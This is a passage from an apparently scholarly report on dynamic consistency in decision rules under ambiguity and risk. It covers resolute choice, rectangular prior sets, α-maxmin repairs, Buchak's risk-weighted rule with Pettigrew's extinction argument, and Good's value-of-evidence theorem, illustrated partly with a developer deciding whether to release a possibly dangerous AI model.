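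The drawback is that her range no longer reflects only what she thinks about the danger. Two developers who start with the same range and see the same warning can end up with different ranges because they had different plans. Hanany and Klibanoff describe consistency as a kind of rationalisation, since the updated preferences support the earlier choice. Anyone who needs to know how dangerous the model is should ask for the full range before the developer removes any priors.

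### Should the plan bind someone who now prefers otherwise?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends letting past risks affect present choices. He argues, as quoted by Lotito, that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but is still relevant. Machina's chooser therefore includes the closed branches when she scores her present options. After a warning, the developer compares "release after a clean result, shelve now" with "release after a clean result, release now". These score 25.3 and 25, as they did at the start, so she prefers to shelve. Lotito treats this as equivalent in substance to resolute choice, although on Machina's approach the developer doesn't have to overcome a contrary preference.

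A branch that can no longer be reached can still affect what someone has reason to do. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson consider someone who can give a good to one person outright or, at a small cost to whoever receives it, toss a coin to choose between two others. She tosses the coin to be fair. Once it has landed, giving the good to the first person would avoid the cost, but it would also remove the benefit of having given the other two an equal chance. What happened earlier therefore gives her a reason to honour the result.

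Bradley and Stefánsson don't think this defence works for ambiguity. When yellow wins in Ellsberg's urn, the plan to bet on black has a known 2/3 chance of success at the start. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the chance that it is black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The known chance was her reason for preferring the plan, and keeping to the plan doesn't restore it. In their view, being resolute here means ignoring a change in information that she had foreseen. They would rather give up reduction, the requirement that a staged plan have the same value as its one-shot counterpart.

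The charge that resolute choosers ignore information seems too strong. The resolute bettor in Jaffray and Jeleva's urn responds to every draw, and under her plan, the developer shelves precisely because of the warning. She refuses only to score the plan again with her new range. But Bradley and Stefánsson are probably right that there is nothing left to protect. The developer gets no benefit from the clean result that didn't come, so it is hard to see how she has consumed that risk.

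Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opposes resolute choice in general. The book defends the axioms of expected utility using money pumps, which are series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave a person worse off. The arguments rely on a principle much like McClennen's separability. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this amounts to assuming that people have no memory. Replying to another proposal for letting earlier options count, Gustafsson says that a person may remember what she could have chosen before, but this gives her no reason to reject an option now.

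The main argument for resolute choice is that it avoids waste, since a sophisticated chooser may pay to be bound to a plan she could have followed for free. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of the book that introduced resolute choice, McClennen accepts that this argument depends on whether people can carry out their resolutions.

Even if the developer can keep her resolution, the argument from waste seems to give her a better reason to make it than to keep it. By the time the warning comes, she has already saved the fee, and releasing the model won't make her pay it. A defender of resoluteness can reply that she saved the fee only because she was the kind of person who would shelve the model. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that gives her a reason to shelve it now, when she scores releasing it higher.

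The developer also has a reason to shelve that doesn't depend on loyalty to the plan. She wants to release because the warning leaves the lower end of her range at zero, but with a single estimate at the middle of the range, she would have wanted to shelve. The bettor in Ellsberg's urn has no such reason to distrust her later ranking, so the case for holding her to her plan is weaker. Resoluteness is easiest to defend when the plan corrects a known fault in the way the chooser updates. It applies only to situations the plan covered, so the developer is still free to reconsider if the test equipment turns out to have been faulty, whereas a block by an outside body would not leave her free to do so.

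## Rebuilding the rule one stage at a time

A chooser could keep her later preferences, rather than override them as a resolute chooser does, and change how she scores plans at the start to match. Epstein and Schneider (2003) showed in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that a chooser who follows maximin at every point in a tree is dynamically consistent if and only if her set of priors is rectangular and she updates it prior by prior. They present this as the counterpart of the link between expected utility and Bayes' rule.

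### How to build a rectangular set

To build a set that contains every combination of one-step-ahead and later conditional probabilities:

1. At each point in the tree, write down the range of probabilities for the next piece of news.
2. Pick one value from each range and multiply along the branches, which gives a prior over complete paths.
3. Do this for every possible selection and collect the results.

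The chooser can use any ranges in step 1. If she already has a set of priors, she takes the ranges from it, and the procedure gives the smallest rectangular set that contains the original set.

The new set can be much wider. Epstein and Schneider use a version of Ellsberg's urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red, between 15 and 45 are black, and the rest are yellow. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. The probability that it isn't yellow ranges from 1/2 (with 15 black balls) to 5/6 (with 45). If it isn't yellow, the probability that it is red ranges from 2/3 (with 15 black balls) down to 2/5 (with 45). In the original set, the number of black balls determines both probabilities. The rectangular set also combines probabilities that come from different numbers of black balls. Pairing 5/6 with 2/3 makes the probability of red 5/9, and pairing 1/2 with 2/5 makes it 1/5, although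 the chooser knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

Suppose yellow wins whichever colour she bets on. Her lowest chances of winning are:

| Bet | At the start, original set | At the start, rectangular set | After "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | **2/3** | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Red | 1/2 | **1/2** | **2/5** |

With the original set she switches from black to red, as before, but with the rectangular set she prefers red throughout. This makes her consistent, but only because she has given up the preference for known odds that led her to use a set of priors. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this and conclude that "in some settings, ambiguity may render dynamic consistency problematic".

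We can see why the wider, rectangular set works by imagining an opponent who picks the prior that is worst for the chooser. Under the original set, the opponent must settle on one number of black balls before the announcement, but under the rectangular set the opponent can pick again afterward. The chooser already allows for this second pick when she plans, so her scores after the announcement are the ones she expected.

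Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the announcer first said whether the ball was red, the original urn set would already be rectangular, and she could keep both that set and her preference for black.

Some sets of priors need no widening because the chooser formed them one stage at a time. In Epstein and Schneider's example, a quantity goes up or down by one each period, and she knows only that the chance of a rise lies in a certain range, whatever happened before. But when she knows a fact that spans several stages, such as the number of red balls or the error rates of a test, widening adds priors that contradict it. The developer's rectangular set, for instance, includes a prior under which no model is dangerous and yet 18% of models trigger a warning, even though she knows that the test gives false alarms for only 10% of safe models.

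A maximin developer doesn't need that set, since her choice doesn't reverse with the original one. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), distinguish consistency of the best decision from consistency of the whole ranking. A rectangular set gives a maximin chooser both if every observation is possible, but in general neither kind of consistency implies the other. Someone who only needs her best plan to stay best can therefore test it for reversal before widening the set.

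### Experts whom nobody consulted

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat each prior as the opinion of an expert on a board. If every expert thinks one policy is better than another, the board recommends it. If they disagree, the board applies maximin. To make this procedure consistent, Bastianello and colleagues add experts to the board under three conditions:

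- The enlarged board gives the same range of probabilities for each piece of news that might arrive.
- It agrees with the original board about every comparison once the news has arrived.
- Every original expert can still block a unanimous verdict.

The largest board that meets these conditions is the smallest rectangular set containing the original. Each new member combines one expert's probabilities for the news with other experts' beliefs after each piece of news.

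Their example concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. All the experts give low sensitivity a probability of 1/3, but they disagree about how to divide the rest between medium and high. One expert rules out high sensitivity, and another rules out medium. The board will later learn whether sensitivity is high. A new member can combine the first expert's certainty that it isn't high with the second expert's belief that it must be low if it isn't high. This member is then certain that sensitivity is low, although every original expert gives that a probability of only 1/3.

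One policy succeeds if sensitivity is medium or high, and a second succeeds only if it is low. Every original expert prefers the first, giving it a 2/3 chance of success against 1/3 for the second. On the enlarged board, the lowest chance of success is 0 for the first policy and 1/9 for the second, so the board chooses the second, which all its original members ranked lower. Bastianello and colleagues accept this as a response to the increase in ambiguity. It is hard to imagine the original experts accepting it, since they had no disagreement about these two policies that would call for caution.

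Epstein and Schneider partly answer the complaint about invented beliefs. They distinguish the probability laws that the chooser thinks possible from the set she uses to make choices, which also reflects her reasoning about later stages. An organisation could therefore report the original range to anyone who asks about the risk and use the wider set only for its own decisions. But the board would still have overruled the experts' unanimous advice.

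In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) argues that the widening should not change the chooser's beliefs about what matters to her, and gives an example in which it does. A policymaker uses a study of another population to decide whether to approve a policy. The effect in the study population is −2 or +2, with equal probability, and the effect in the target population is within 1 of that. Under all the policymaker's priors, the target effect averages zero, so if it averages −t in the bad case, it averages +t in the good case, with t between 1 and 3. Approving the policy whatever the study finds therefore has an expected benefit of zero.

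Suppose the study gets the sign right 90% of the time. The lowest expected benefit is −2.4 after a bad result, with t at 3, and 0.8 after a good result, with t at 1. The two results are equally likely, so a policymaker who works backwards through the stages scores blanket approval at −0.8 and prefers blanket rejection, which scores 0. Blanket approval would average zero if the effect size were the same after both results, but the wider set allows a large effect after a bad result and a small one after a good result. A more accurate study lowers the score of blanket approval further.

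Assuming all the priors agree on how likely each result is, Lim proves exactly when the beliefs survive. Roughly, the chooser must have exact probabilities for everything she could learn about from the data, and her doubts about the rest must not link one case to another. Lim recommends working stage by stage only when the beliefs survive.

### Why a rectangular set does not rescue intermediate α

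Maximin choosers can stay consistent by restricting themselves to a rectangular set of probabilities. Beissner, Lin and Riedel (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent α-Maxmin Expected Utility*, show that a rectangular set does not guarantee consistency when α is strictly between 0 and 1.

In their example, something moves up or down twice. The probability of going up can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4 on the first move, on the second move after an up, and on the second move after a down. The set of priors contains every combination of these probabilities, so it is rectangular. Option X pays 8 if the moves are up then down, 4 if they are down then up, and 0 otherwise. Option Y pays 4.1 if the first move is up and 2.2 if it is down. Utility equals the payoff, and α is 1/2.

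| Point in the tree | X: lowest and highest | X: score | Y: lowest and highest | Y: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a first move up | 2 and 6 | 4 | 4.1 and 4.1 | **4.1** |
| After a first move down | 1 and 3 | 2 | 2.2 and 2.2 | **2.2** |
| At the start | 1.25 and 5.25 | **3.25** | 2.675 and 3.625 | 3.15 |

At the start, the lowest expected value of X is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.25, which occurs when the first move is up with probability 1/4 and the later probabilities are also unfavourable. The highest is 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 3 = 5.25. The chooser therefore prefers X at the start, but prefers Y after the first move, whichever way it goes.

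This happens because the two extreme priors assign different probabilities to a move up, after which X has its widest spread. The best-case prior gives a move up probability 3/4 and X an expected value of 6 after it, while the worst-case prior gives them as 1/4 and 2. Averaging the two priors therefore gives the 6 three times as much weight as the 2. At the start, she in effect values X at 5 after a move up and 1.5 after a move down, but once the move has happened, she values it at 4 and 2 respectively.

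With α = 1 this can't happen, because a single prior in the rectangular set gives the worst case at every point. The same is true of the best case when α = 0. Beissner and colleagues say their example carries over to every α in between.

*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) gives a test for this kind of failure in a broad class of decision rules. A chooser using one of these rules is consistent exactly when scoring an option in one go gives the same answer as scoring it at the next stage and then scoring the result. X fails the test because it scores 3.25 in one go and 3 in stages.

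### Scoring each stage afresh

Beissner and colleagues' repair is to adopt the second number. The chooser begins with the final payoffs and works backwards, and at each point she computes

V now = α × (lowest expected value of V at the next stage) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value of V at the next stage)

For X, the values at the next stage are 4 and 2. Their expected value is 2.5 if the chance of a move up is 1/4 and 3.5 if it is 3/4, so X scores 3 at the start. Y still scores 3.15 and now ranks higher at every stage.

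They prove that this rule is always consistent: if one option scores at least as high as another at every point of a later stage, it also does so earlier. This holds because raising the later scores raises the expected value under every prior, including the lowest and highest expected values. The chooser here works backward from the later scores themselves, whereas a sophisticated chooser works backward only from her predicted actions.

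Keeping α constant at each stage doesn't keep it constant overall. Getting a score of 3 for X from its worst case of 1.25 and best case of 5.25 requires a weight of about 0.56 on the worst case, while Y still requires 0.5. Beissner and colleagues show that the implied overall weight generally depends on the option and changes over time. So a committee that announces "α = 0.5 at every stage" hasn't said how much weight it gives to the worst case of any particular plan.

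When each step has only two possible results, the repaired rule treats each step the way the original rule treats a simple range. With α = 1/2 it uses the midpoint, so the chooser in this example maximises expected utility, treating every move as a fair coin toss. That explains her consistency, but it also means she no longer responds to ambiguity. With α = 0.75, she behaves like a maximin chooser whose range at each step is 3/8 to 5/8. Beissner and colleagues find a similar result for decisions in continuous time. If the range is symmetric around zero and α is above 1/2, applying the rule at every instant is the same as applying maximin to a range 2α − 1 times as wide.

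The number of stages also matters, most of all for the plain Hurwicz criterion. Fargier and Guillaume give the example of a payoff of 1 that requires two favourable steps, with 0 everywhere else. It is worth 1 − α when scored in one go and (1 − α)² when scored in stages. With α = 1/2, scoring in stages puts a weight of 31/32 on a catastrophe that could strike at any of five stages, and 1/32 on one that requires five safeguards to fail one after another. Scoring in one go gives both a weight of 1/2. Scoring in stages at least distinguishes the two cases, but the weights come from how someone divided the process into stages, not from evidence about the safeguards.

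### What the repair does to the developer

For the developer with α = 1/2, releasing the model still scores 5 after a warning and about 29.39 after a clean result, and the probability of a warning is still between 0.10 and 0.18. "Release regardless" therefore scores 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 29.39 = 26.95 when that probability is 0.10 and 25.00 when it is 0.18, for an average of about 25.98. "Shelve on a warning" scores 0 instead of 5 after a warning, so its average is about 25.28.

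| Strategy | Scored in one go | Scored in stages | Implied overall weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release regardless | 25 | **25.98** | 0.40 |
| Shelve on a warning | **25.3** | 25.28 | 0.51 |

The developer now plans to release the model whatever the test shows, and she will carry out this plan. This removes the reversal, but it also removes the caution of her original plan, which was to shelve the model after a warning. The repair could only have this result, because it changes her preferences at the start and leaves her preferences after a warning as they were. Under the original rule she planned to shelve the model after a warning if α was above about 0.45, but now she plans to do so only if α is above 0.6.

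Her choices match those of an expected utility maximiser who puts the probability of danger at about 4% and slightly misjudges the test. The maximiser thinks the test catches 87% of dangerous models (actually 90%) and gives false alarms for 10.9% of safe ones (actually 10%). After a warning, the maximiser puts the probability of danger at 25%, below the 30% at which releasing breaks even.

The repair also makes a plan's score depend on information that the plan ignores. Without a test, releasing the model would score 25, and the developer would prefer the safer project at 25.2. With the test, "release regardless" scores 25.98, so she trains the model and releases it even after a warning. Nothing about the model or the consequences of releasing it has changed, so she has given up reduction. Anyone who can add or remove an interim report can influence her decision, which seems a serious weakness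 in a rule for approving risky projects.

She can restore the caution by raising α after a warning, since Beissner and colleagues' theorem allows α to vary from one point to another. If α rises from 0.5 to 0.65 after a warning, as suggested earlier, "release regardless" scores about 24.93 at the start and "shelve on a warning" stays at 25.28, so she plans to shelve on a warning and does so. But the caution comes from the higher α, which she has to justify separately.

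### Ordinal rules

Another possibility is to use a formula that gives the same answer whether it is applied all at once or in stages. Fargier and Guillaume propose two such formulas, which they call ordinal uninorms, for cases of complete ignorance. The cautious one is the threshold rule described earlier, which counts an option's best payoff only if no payoff falls below the threshold. The adventurous one judges an option by its best payoff if any payoff reaches the threshold, and otherwise by its worst.

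The chooser can replace any part of the tree with its score without changing the score of the whole tree. The original Hurwicz criterion lacks this property, as the example with a payoff that needed two favourable steps showed.

The ordinal rules can also choose compromises that the Hurwicz criterion never would. Suppose one option pays 0.55 for certain, another pays 0.39 or 0.7, and a third pays 0.2 or 0.9. As α falls below 1/2, the Hurwicz criterion switches from the first option to the third, and it never picks the second. The cautious rule picks the second when the threshold is above 0.2 and no higher than 0.39. Fargier and Guillaume prefer this rule to the adventurous one, under which one good payoff can outweigh any number of terrible ones.

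Neither rule would help the developer, though. The test misses some dangerous models, so any plan in which she ever releases the model could result in −70. With a threshold of, say, −10, the cautious rule scores all such plans at −70, so she would have to shelve the model even after a clean result. The adventurous rule scores them all at 30, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A later paper, *Sequential decision making under ordinal uncertainty*, extends the approach to outcomes that the chooser can rank as more or less possible. The extended approach is closer to fitting the information a test provides, but it still doesn't use the numerical error rates.

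### Consistency only for the results she expects

Hill questions whether the maximin rule needs repair. If the right decision tree is the one the chooser has in mind, dynamic consistency requires only that she prefer now any option she would prefer in every situation she envisages.

Hill's numbers for the drug investor also apply to the urn. Suppose a maximin bettor thinks the announcer will say nothing with probability 2/3, "yellow" with a probability between 1/12 and 1/6, and "not yellow" otherwise. She wins if the ball is yellow, whichever colour she bets on. As before, she prefers red if she hears "not yellow" and black if she hears nothing. At the start she prefers black, by about 0.53 to 0.39. This is consistent with her later preferences because they depend on which message she hears, so she can make Ellsberg's choices without violating Hill's condition.

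Hill still uses a rectangular set for the bettor's initial beliefs, but builds it from the tree she has in mind. The set combines every probability she gives to the messages with every belief she might hold after each one. This has a similar but smaller drawback, because her probability for red now runs from about 0.28 to 0.47, although she knows that a third of the balls are red.

Conversely, Hill proves that if a consistent maximin chooser expects to hear only "yellow" or "not yellow", her set must be rectangular for that announcement, which rules out Ellsberg's choices. An analyst who finds that a client's set isn't rectangular should therefore check whether they are both using the same tree before calling the client inconsistent. This advice is sensible where people are vague about what they might learn, but it is less useful to the developer, who chose the test and knows its two possible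 results.

Hill's condition does not make choices consistent for intermediate values of α either. The chooser in Beissner and colleagues' example expects one of exactly two results, a move up or a move down. She prefers Y after either result, but under the original α-maxmin rule she prefers X at the start.

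## Risk-averse rules that use exact probabilities

A reversal doesn't require any doubt about the odds. Under risk-weighted expected utility, the rule that Buchak defends, the chooser gives every outcome an exact probability, yet she can still abandon her plan when a situation she foresaw arrives. To score an option under this rule, she takes three steps:

1. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is certain to do at least that well.
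2. Move up to the next-worst outcome. Multiply the improvement in utility by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.
3. Repeat for every better outcome, and add up the results.

The function r turns probabilities into weights. It never decreases as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p for every p, the score is expected utility. For a cautious chooser, r(p) is less than p whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so chances of doing better get less weight than their probability.

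Suppose r(p) = p² in Buchak's day at the beach example. The worst outcome, cold weather, gives 2. The 80% chance of gaining at least 1 more adds 0.8² × 1 = 0.64, and the 40% chance of gaining a further 3 adds 0.4² × 3 = 0.48. The total is 3.12, compared with an expected utility of 4.

Buchak treats attitudes to risk and to ambiguity as independent. Someone with both attitudes could calculate the risk-weighted score under each prior in a set, then use α to weigh the lowest score against the highest.

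### A reversal with known odds

In an invented example, again with r(p) = p², a chooser gets a utility of 5 if a coin toss lands heads. If it lands tails, she chooses between a sure 3 and an 85% chance of 4 (otherwise 0).

| Plan for tails | Score before the toss | Score after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.925² × 4 + 0.5² × 1 = **3.67** | 0.85² × 4 = 2.89 |
| Take the sure 3 | 3 + 0.5² × 2 = 3.50 | **3** |

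She plans to gamble, but takes the sure 3 when tails comes up.

This happens because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among all the outcomes, including those the toss later rules out. Before the toss, 4 ranks in the middle, and its weight of about 0.61 is above its probability of 0.425. Once the coin lands tails, 4 is the best possible outcome, and its weight of 0.72 is below its probability of 0.85. If heads had paid 0 instead of 5, she would have planned from the start to take the sure 3. She plans to gamble if heads pays more than about 3.6.

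Whether she reverses also depends on how cautious she is. With r(p) = p^k, a higher k means more caution, and she reverses on this tree for k between about 1.8 and 3.2. At lower k she gambles throughout, and at higher k she takes the sure 3 throughout.

A curved utility function does not cause this inconsistency. Suppose the payoffs are money and she maximises expected utility, with her utility equal to the square root of the amount. Each extra unit is then worth less to her than the last, which makes her cautious about money. After tails she prefers the sure 3, with an expected utility of 1.73 against 1.70 for the alternative. She also prefers it before the toss, by 1.98 to 1.97, because heads adds the same 1.12 to both plans.

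Defenders of Buchak's rule argue that curved utility can't explain all reasonable caution. Their main evidence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility, but Buchak's rule permits both. For example, if $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million and r(p) = p², the certain million scores 1 and the lottery scores 0.99, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.020 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012.

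Allais's choices can also produce a reversal in the opposite direction, from caution to boldness. Suppose this chooser plans to take the certain $1 million, then learns that the 89% event, in which both options pay $1 million, has not occurred. The lottery now offers a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. It scores 1.65, compared with 1 for the certain $1 million, so she now prefers the lottery.

### Buchak's defence of the rule

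Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, accepts that a naive chooser with such preferences is irrational, but denies that a sophisticated or resolute one is. Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, raises much the same objection to sophisticated choice as Jaffray and Jeleva did, that the chooser can pass up an available strategy that does better in every state. In the coin-toss example, a sophisticated chooser would pay up to 0.17 before the toss to have the sure 3 removed. (In Briggs's own example, she turns down free evidence that comes with a bonus.)

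Buchak's reply is close to the one drawn earlier from Strotz's account. Buchak argues that if a person is a series of selves, no single self can choose the whole strategy, so it isn't available. If two people each make their best choice given what the other will do, and both end up worse off than they might have been, the usual view is that neither was irrational. Buchak thinks the same is true of two selves. If the person as a whole chooses, she can adopt the strategy and be resolute. Either way, on this view, she does not pass up a better strategy she could have chosen.

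This seems to answer the objection that the rule is irrational, but the rule's recommendations still reverse. A chooser must also determine which kind of agent she is before she can work out what the rule requires.

Buchak concedes that the rule has some other drawbacks. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utilities estimate what options will turn out to be worth better than the rule's scores do. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and a second pays 100 if the same coin lands tails and nothing otherwise. With r(p) = p², each bet scores 25, while its expected utility is 50. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors for the two bets add up to 6,250 with the scores of 25 and 5,000 with the expected utilities of 50. Buchak answers that a score should rank options and need not forecast their value, and that a cautious chooser cares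 more about errors in bad states. But then people who follow the rule can't claim to be estimating value accurately in the ordinary sense.

### Humanity's future as a gamble

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies Buchak's rule to the largest risks of all. Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. They usually argue that this does the most expected good. Pettigrew grants their account of what is good, takes it to be total human pleasure minus pain, and changes only the decision rule. The model has four possible futures, with utility measured in years of extraordinarily happy human life:

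| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can slightly lower or raise the probability of extinction, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 adds about a billion units of expected utility, because it raises the probability of the long happy future much more than that of the long miserable one.

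With r(p) = p^1.5, the ranking flips, and raising the probability of extinction scores best. An agent with this function is moderately cautious and would prefer a certain 36 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. The long happy future is the best outcome and very unlikely, so its weight is only about 1/300 of its probability. The long miserable future is weighted at 1.5 times its probability because it is the worst outcome. With these numbers, the ranking flips at an exponent of about 1.4.

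Pettigrew needs a further premise about whose attitude to risk should count. If each donor should use her own attitude, the conclusion applies only to cautious donors. If donors should use the attitudes of the people they affect, with extra weight for the more cautious, the conclusion probably applies to every donor, since most people seem to be risk-averse. Pettigrew is agnostic about whether to accept the conclusion, and expects many readers to reject the longtermists' account of value or their moral theory instead.

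### Whose attitude to risk should count?

The second version builds on Buchak's principle that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude (as explained in Mogensen 2024, *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*). Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution near caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, so Pettigrew's exponent of 1.5 is well within the limit.

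In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that the principle is needed. Pettigrew supports it with the case of a lead hiker who must decide for a roped party in bad weather, knowing that some of the others would rather descend. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people would want the leader to turn back, but think a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent explains that judgment better than the principle does. The duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's attitude to risk.

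They add that the principle breaks down when a choice determines who will exist. For example, a parent might choose between having a child now, with equal chances of a very happy or very unhappy life, and having a different child later, who is certain to be merely satisfied. The earlier child would grow up cautious, an attitude that favours waiting, while the later one would grow up fond of risk, which favours the gamble. Either choice therefore turns out to be wrong by the attitude of the child who results from it.

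Mogensen objects to the order of Pettigrew's calculation, which combines everyone's attitudes into one function r and then applies it to total welfare. Suppose two people both make Allais's choices, and a policy gives one of them the certain $1 million and the other the 10% chance of $5 million. A second policy gives each person the prospect they like less, arranged so that in every state both policies pay the same amounts, but to different people. Both people prefer the first policy, yet Pettigrew's method ranks the policies equally because total welfare is the same in every state. Mogensen finds this hard to reconcile with respect for their attitudes.

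The alternative is to score each person's prospects separately and then combine the scores. But someone who might never exist has no welfare level in some outcomes, so her score is undefined. This is true of most people in Pettigrew's model. Pettigrew replies that we must justify to others our choice of r, not each decision we make with it. Mogensen answers that this would hardly satisfy two people who both wanted the other policy, since the method would rank the policies equally whatever r we used.

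These objections don't affect the first version of the argument, in which a cautious donor uses her own attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's remaining reply, which applies to both versions, is that a donor who most fears a long miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, reducing the probability of that future by a given amount is better if it makes middling and happy futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire, because voluntary extinction is implausible and violent routes, such as war, might leave survivors in a worse world. This reply seems the most persuasive, because someone who fully accepts Buchak's rule has to take it seriously.

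### When the probabilities of very good and very bad futures change

Neither Pettigrew nor these critics apply the rule to a series of revised estimates for Pettigrew's four futures. The calculations below are this report's own, except for the two-planet case. They keep Pettigrew's utilities and r(p) = p^1.5.

| Long happy future | Long miserable future | The rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | Hastening extinction |
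| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 30 million | Delaying it |
| 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 10 million | Delaying it |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Delaying it |

Expected utility favours delay in every row. Under Buchak's rule, fairly small revisions to the probabilities change the advice, and nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of three. Both long futures are a hundred times more likely in the last row than in the first, and the rule's advice differs between those rows even though the ratio between their probabilities is the same.

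A change of advice after news is not in itself a reversal, but the model produces one of those too. Suppose people will one day learn whether humanity is heading for one of the two extreme futures, and could still choose extinction then, with the same utility of 10⁴. At the start, the plans score as follows:

- Continue, but choose extinction if an extreme future is coming: about 10¹¹.
- Choose extinction now: 10⁴.
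- Continue whatever happens: about −10¹².

The first plan is best. But if the news arrives, the long happy future has a probability of 99%. Continuing then scores about 10¹⁹, so the chooser no longer wants extinction.

What she does now depends on how she plans. A naive chooser continues, expecting to stop later if necessary, and then doesn't stop. A resolute chooser also continues, but would carry out the plan. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she won't stop, so she is left with the last two plans and chooses extinction now. She does this to prevent her later self from taking a gamble that the later self will rightly think is 99% likely to succeed, which is a very weak reason for a choice nobody can undo.

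The rule can also penalise waiting for a new option. In a case from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, civilisations on two planets have a 30% chance of all becoming dystopias and a 70% chance of all becoming utopias, worth −100 and 100 per planet. With r(p) = p², this gamble is worse than extinction on either planet. If people on one planet wait before choosing extinction, they have a 50% chance of becoming able to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. Immediate extinction scores −2, but waiting scores −15.5. Waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this cuts the weight on utopia to a quarter of what it was but the weight on dystopia only to about half.

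A chooser who accepts the rule therefore has reason to look for actions whose ranking stays the same when probability estimates change. Moving probability from the long miserable future to a better one raises the score whatever the current estimates are, provided that r rises with p. Such work may be difficult or expensive, but a new estimate can't make it harmful. The case for hastening extinction depends on the exponent, the exact probabilities and how the chooser expects to behave later, so it gives her no good reason to do anything irreversible.

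## Deciding whether to seek more evidence

So far the developer's decision tree has included the test as a fixed step, but usually someone must first decide whether to run it. Unlike an expected utility maximiser, a chooser whose rule can reverse its ranking of the options may pay for a test that will not change the choice, or pay to avoid a free one.

### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved the second half of this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). If someone can look at evidence for free before choosing from a fixed list of actions, looking never lowers her expected utility. It raises her expected utility if some result she considers possible would make a different action strictly better than the one she would otherwise choose. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) traces the idea back to an article Hosiasson published in 1931, and Skyrms's *The Value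 of Knowledge* describes two manuscript pages in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s.

Without a survey, the house buyer's best action is to buy, which scores 5. This is the sum of 6.4 from the cases where the report would have been clean and −1.4 from the cases where it would have been bad. With a survey, she can walk away if the report is bad, which replaces the −1.4 with 0 and raises her score to 6.4. The survey is therefore worth 1.4, which is the most she should pay for it.

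For the general proof, let f(a, e) be the probability of result e multiplied by the expected utility of action a after that result.

- If she chooses now, she picks one action and adds up f(a, e) over all the results. Her best total is max over a of Σₑ f(a, e).
- If she looks first, she picks the best action for each result. Her total is Σₑ of max over a of f(a, e).

After every result, she can still take the action that is best without evidence, and she switches only when another action contributes more. So the second total can't be smaller than the first.

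The theorem is about expected utility, so true evidence can still lead someone to a worse outcome in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in has utility 8, and going out has utility 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Without more evidence she stays in, because going out has an expected utility of 7. If she learns that it isn't raining, she goes out, and if it turns out to be windy she gets 6 instead of 8. But learning whether it is raining raises her expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

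Skyrms makes the proof's assumptions explicit. The chooser maximises expected utility and is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then pick the best action. Running the test must also leave the situation unchanged. Costello breaks this condition in a film when he strikes a match to check that it is dry, because the test uses up the match.

Pettigrew also requires that exactly one of the possible reports be true in each state. Suppose a man's handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. He says "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, so its expected value is −1/3 at the start. A listener who updates only on his words gives teal a probability of 1/2 after either statement, so she values the bet at 1/2 and always takes it. What he says is always true, but on average she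 would have done better not to hear it. Someone who reads a test report without asking how its writers chose what to include runs the same risk.

The proof requires that the chooser switch only to an action that contributes more to the plan's starting score. This step fails under the α-maxmin rule, because the action she prefers after seeing a result can lower that score.

### When every result widens the range

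Evidence can widen the range of probabilities for an event whatever the result, although people expect it to narrow the range, at least on average. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) studied such cases in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* and called the effect dilation.

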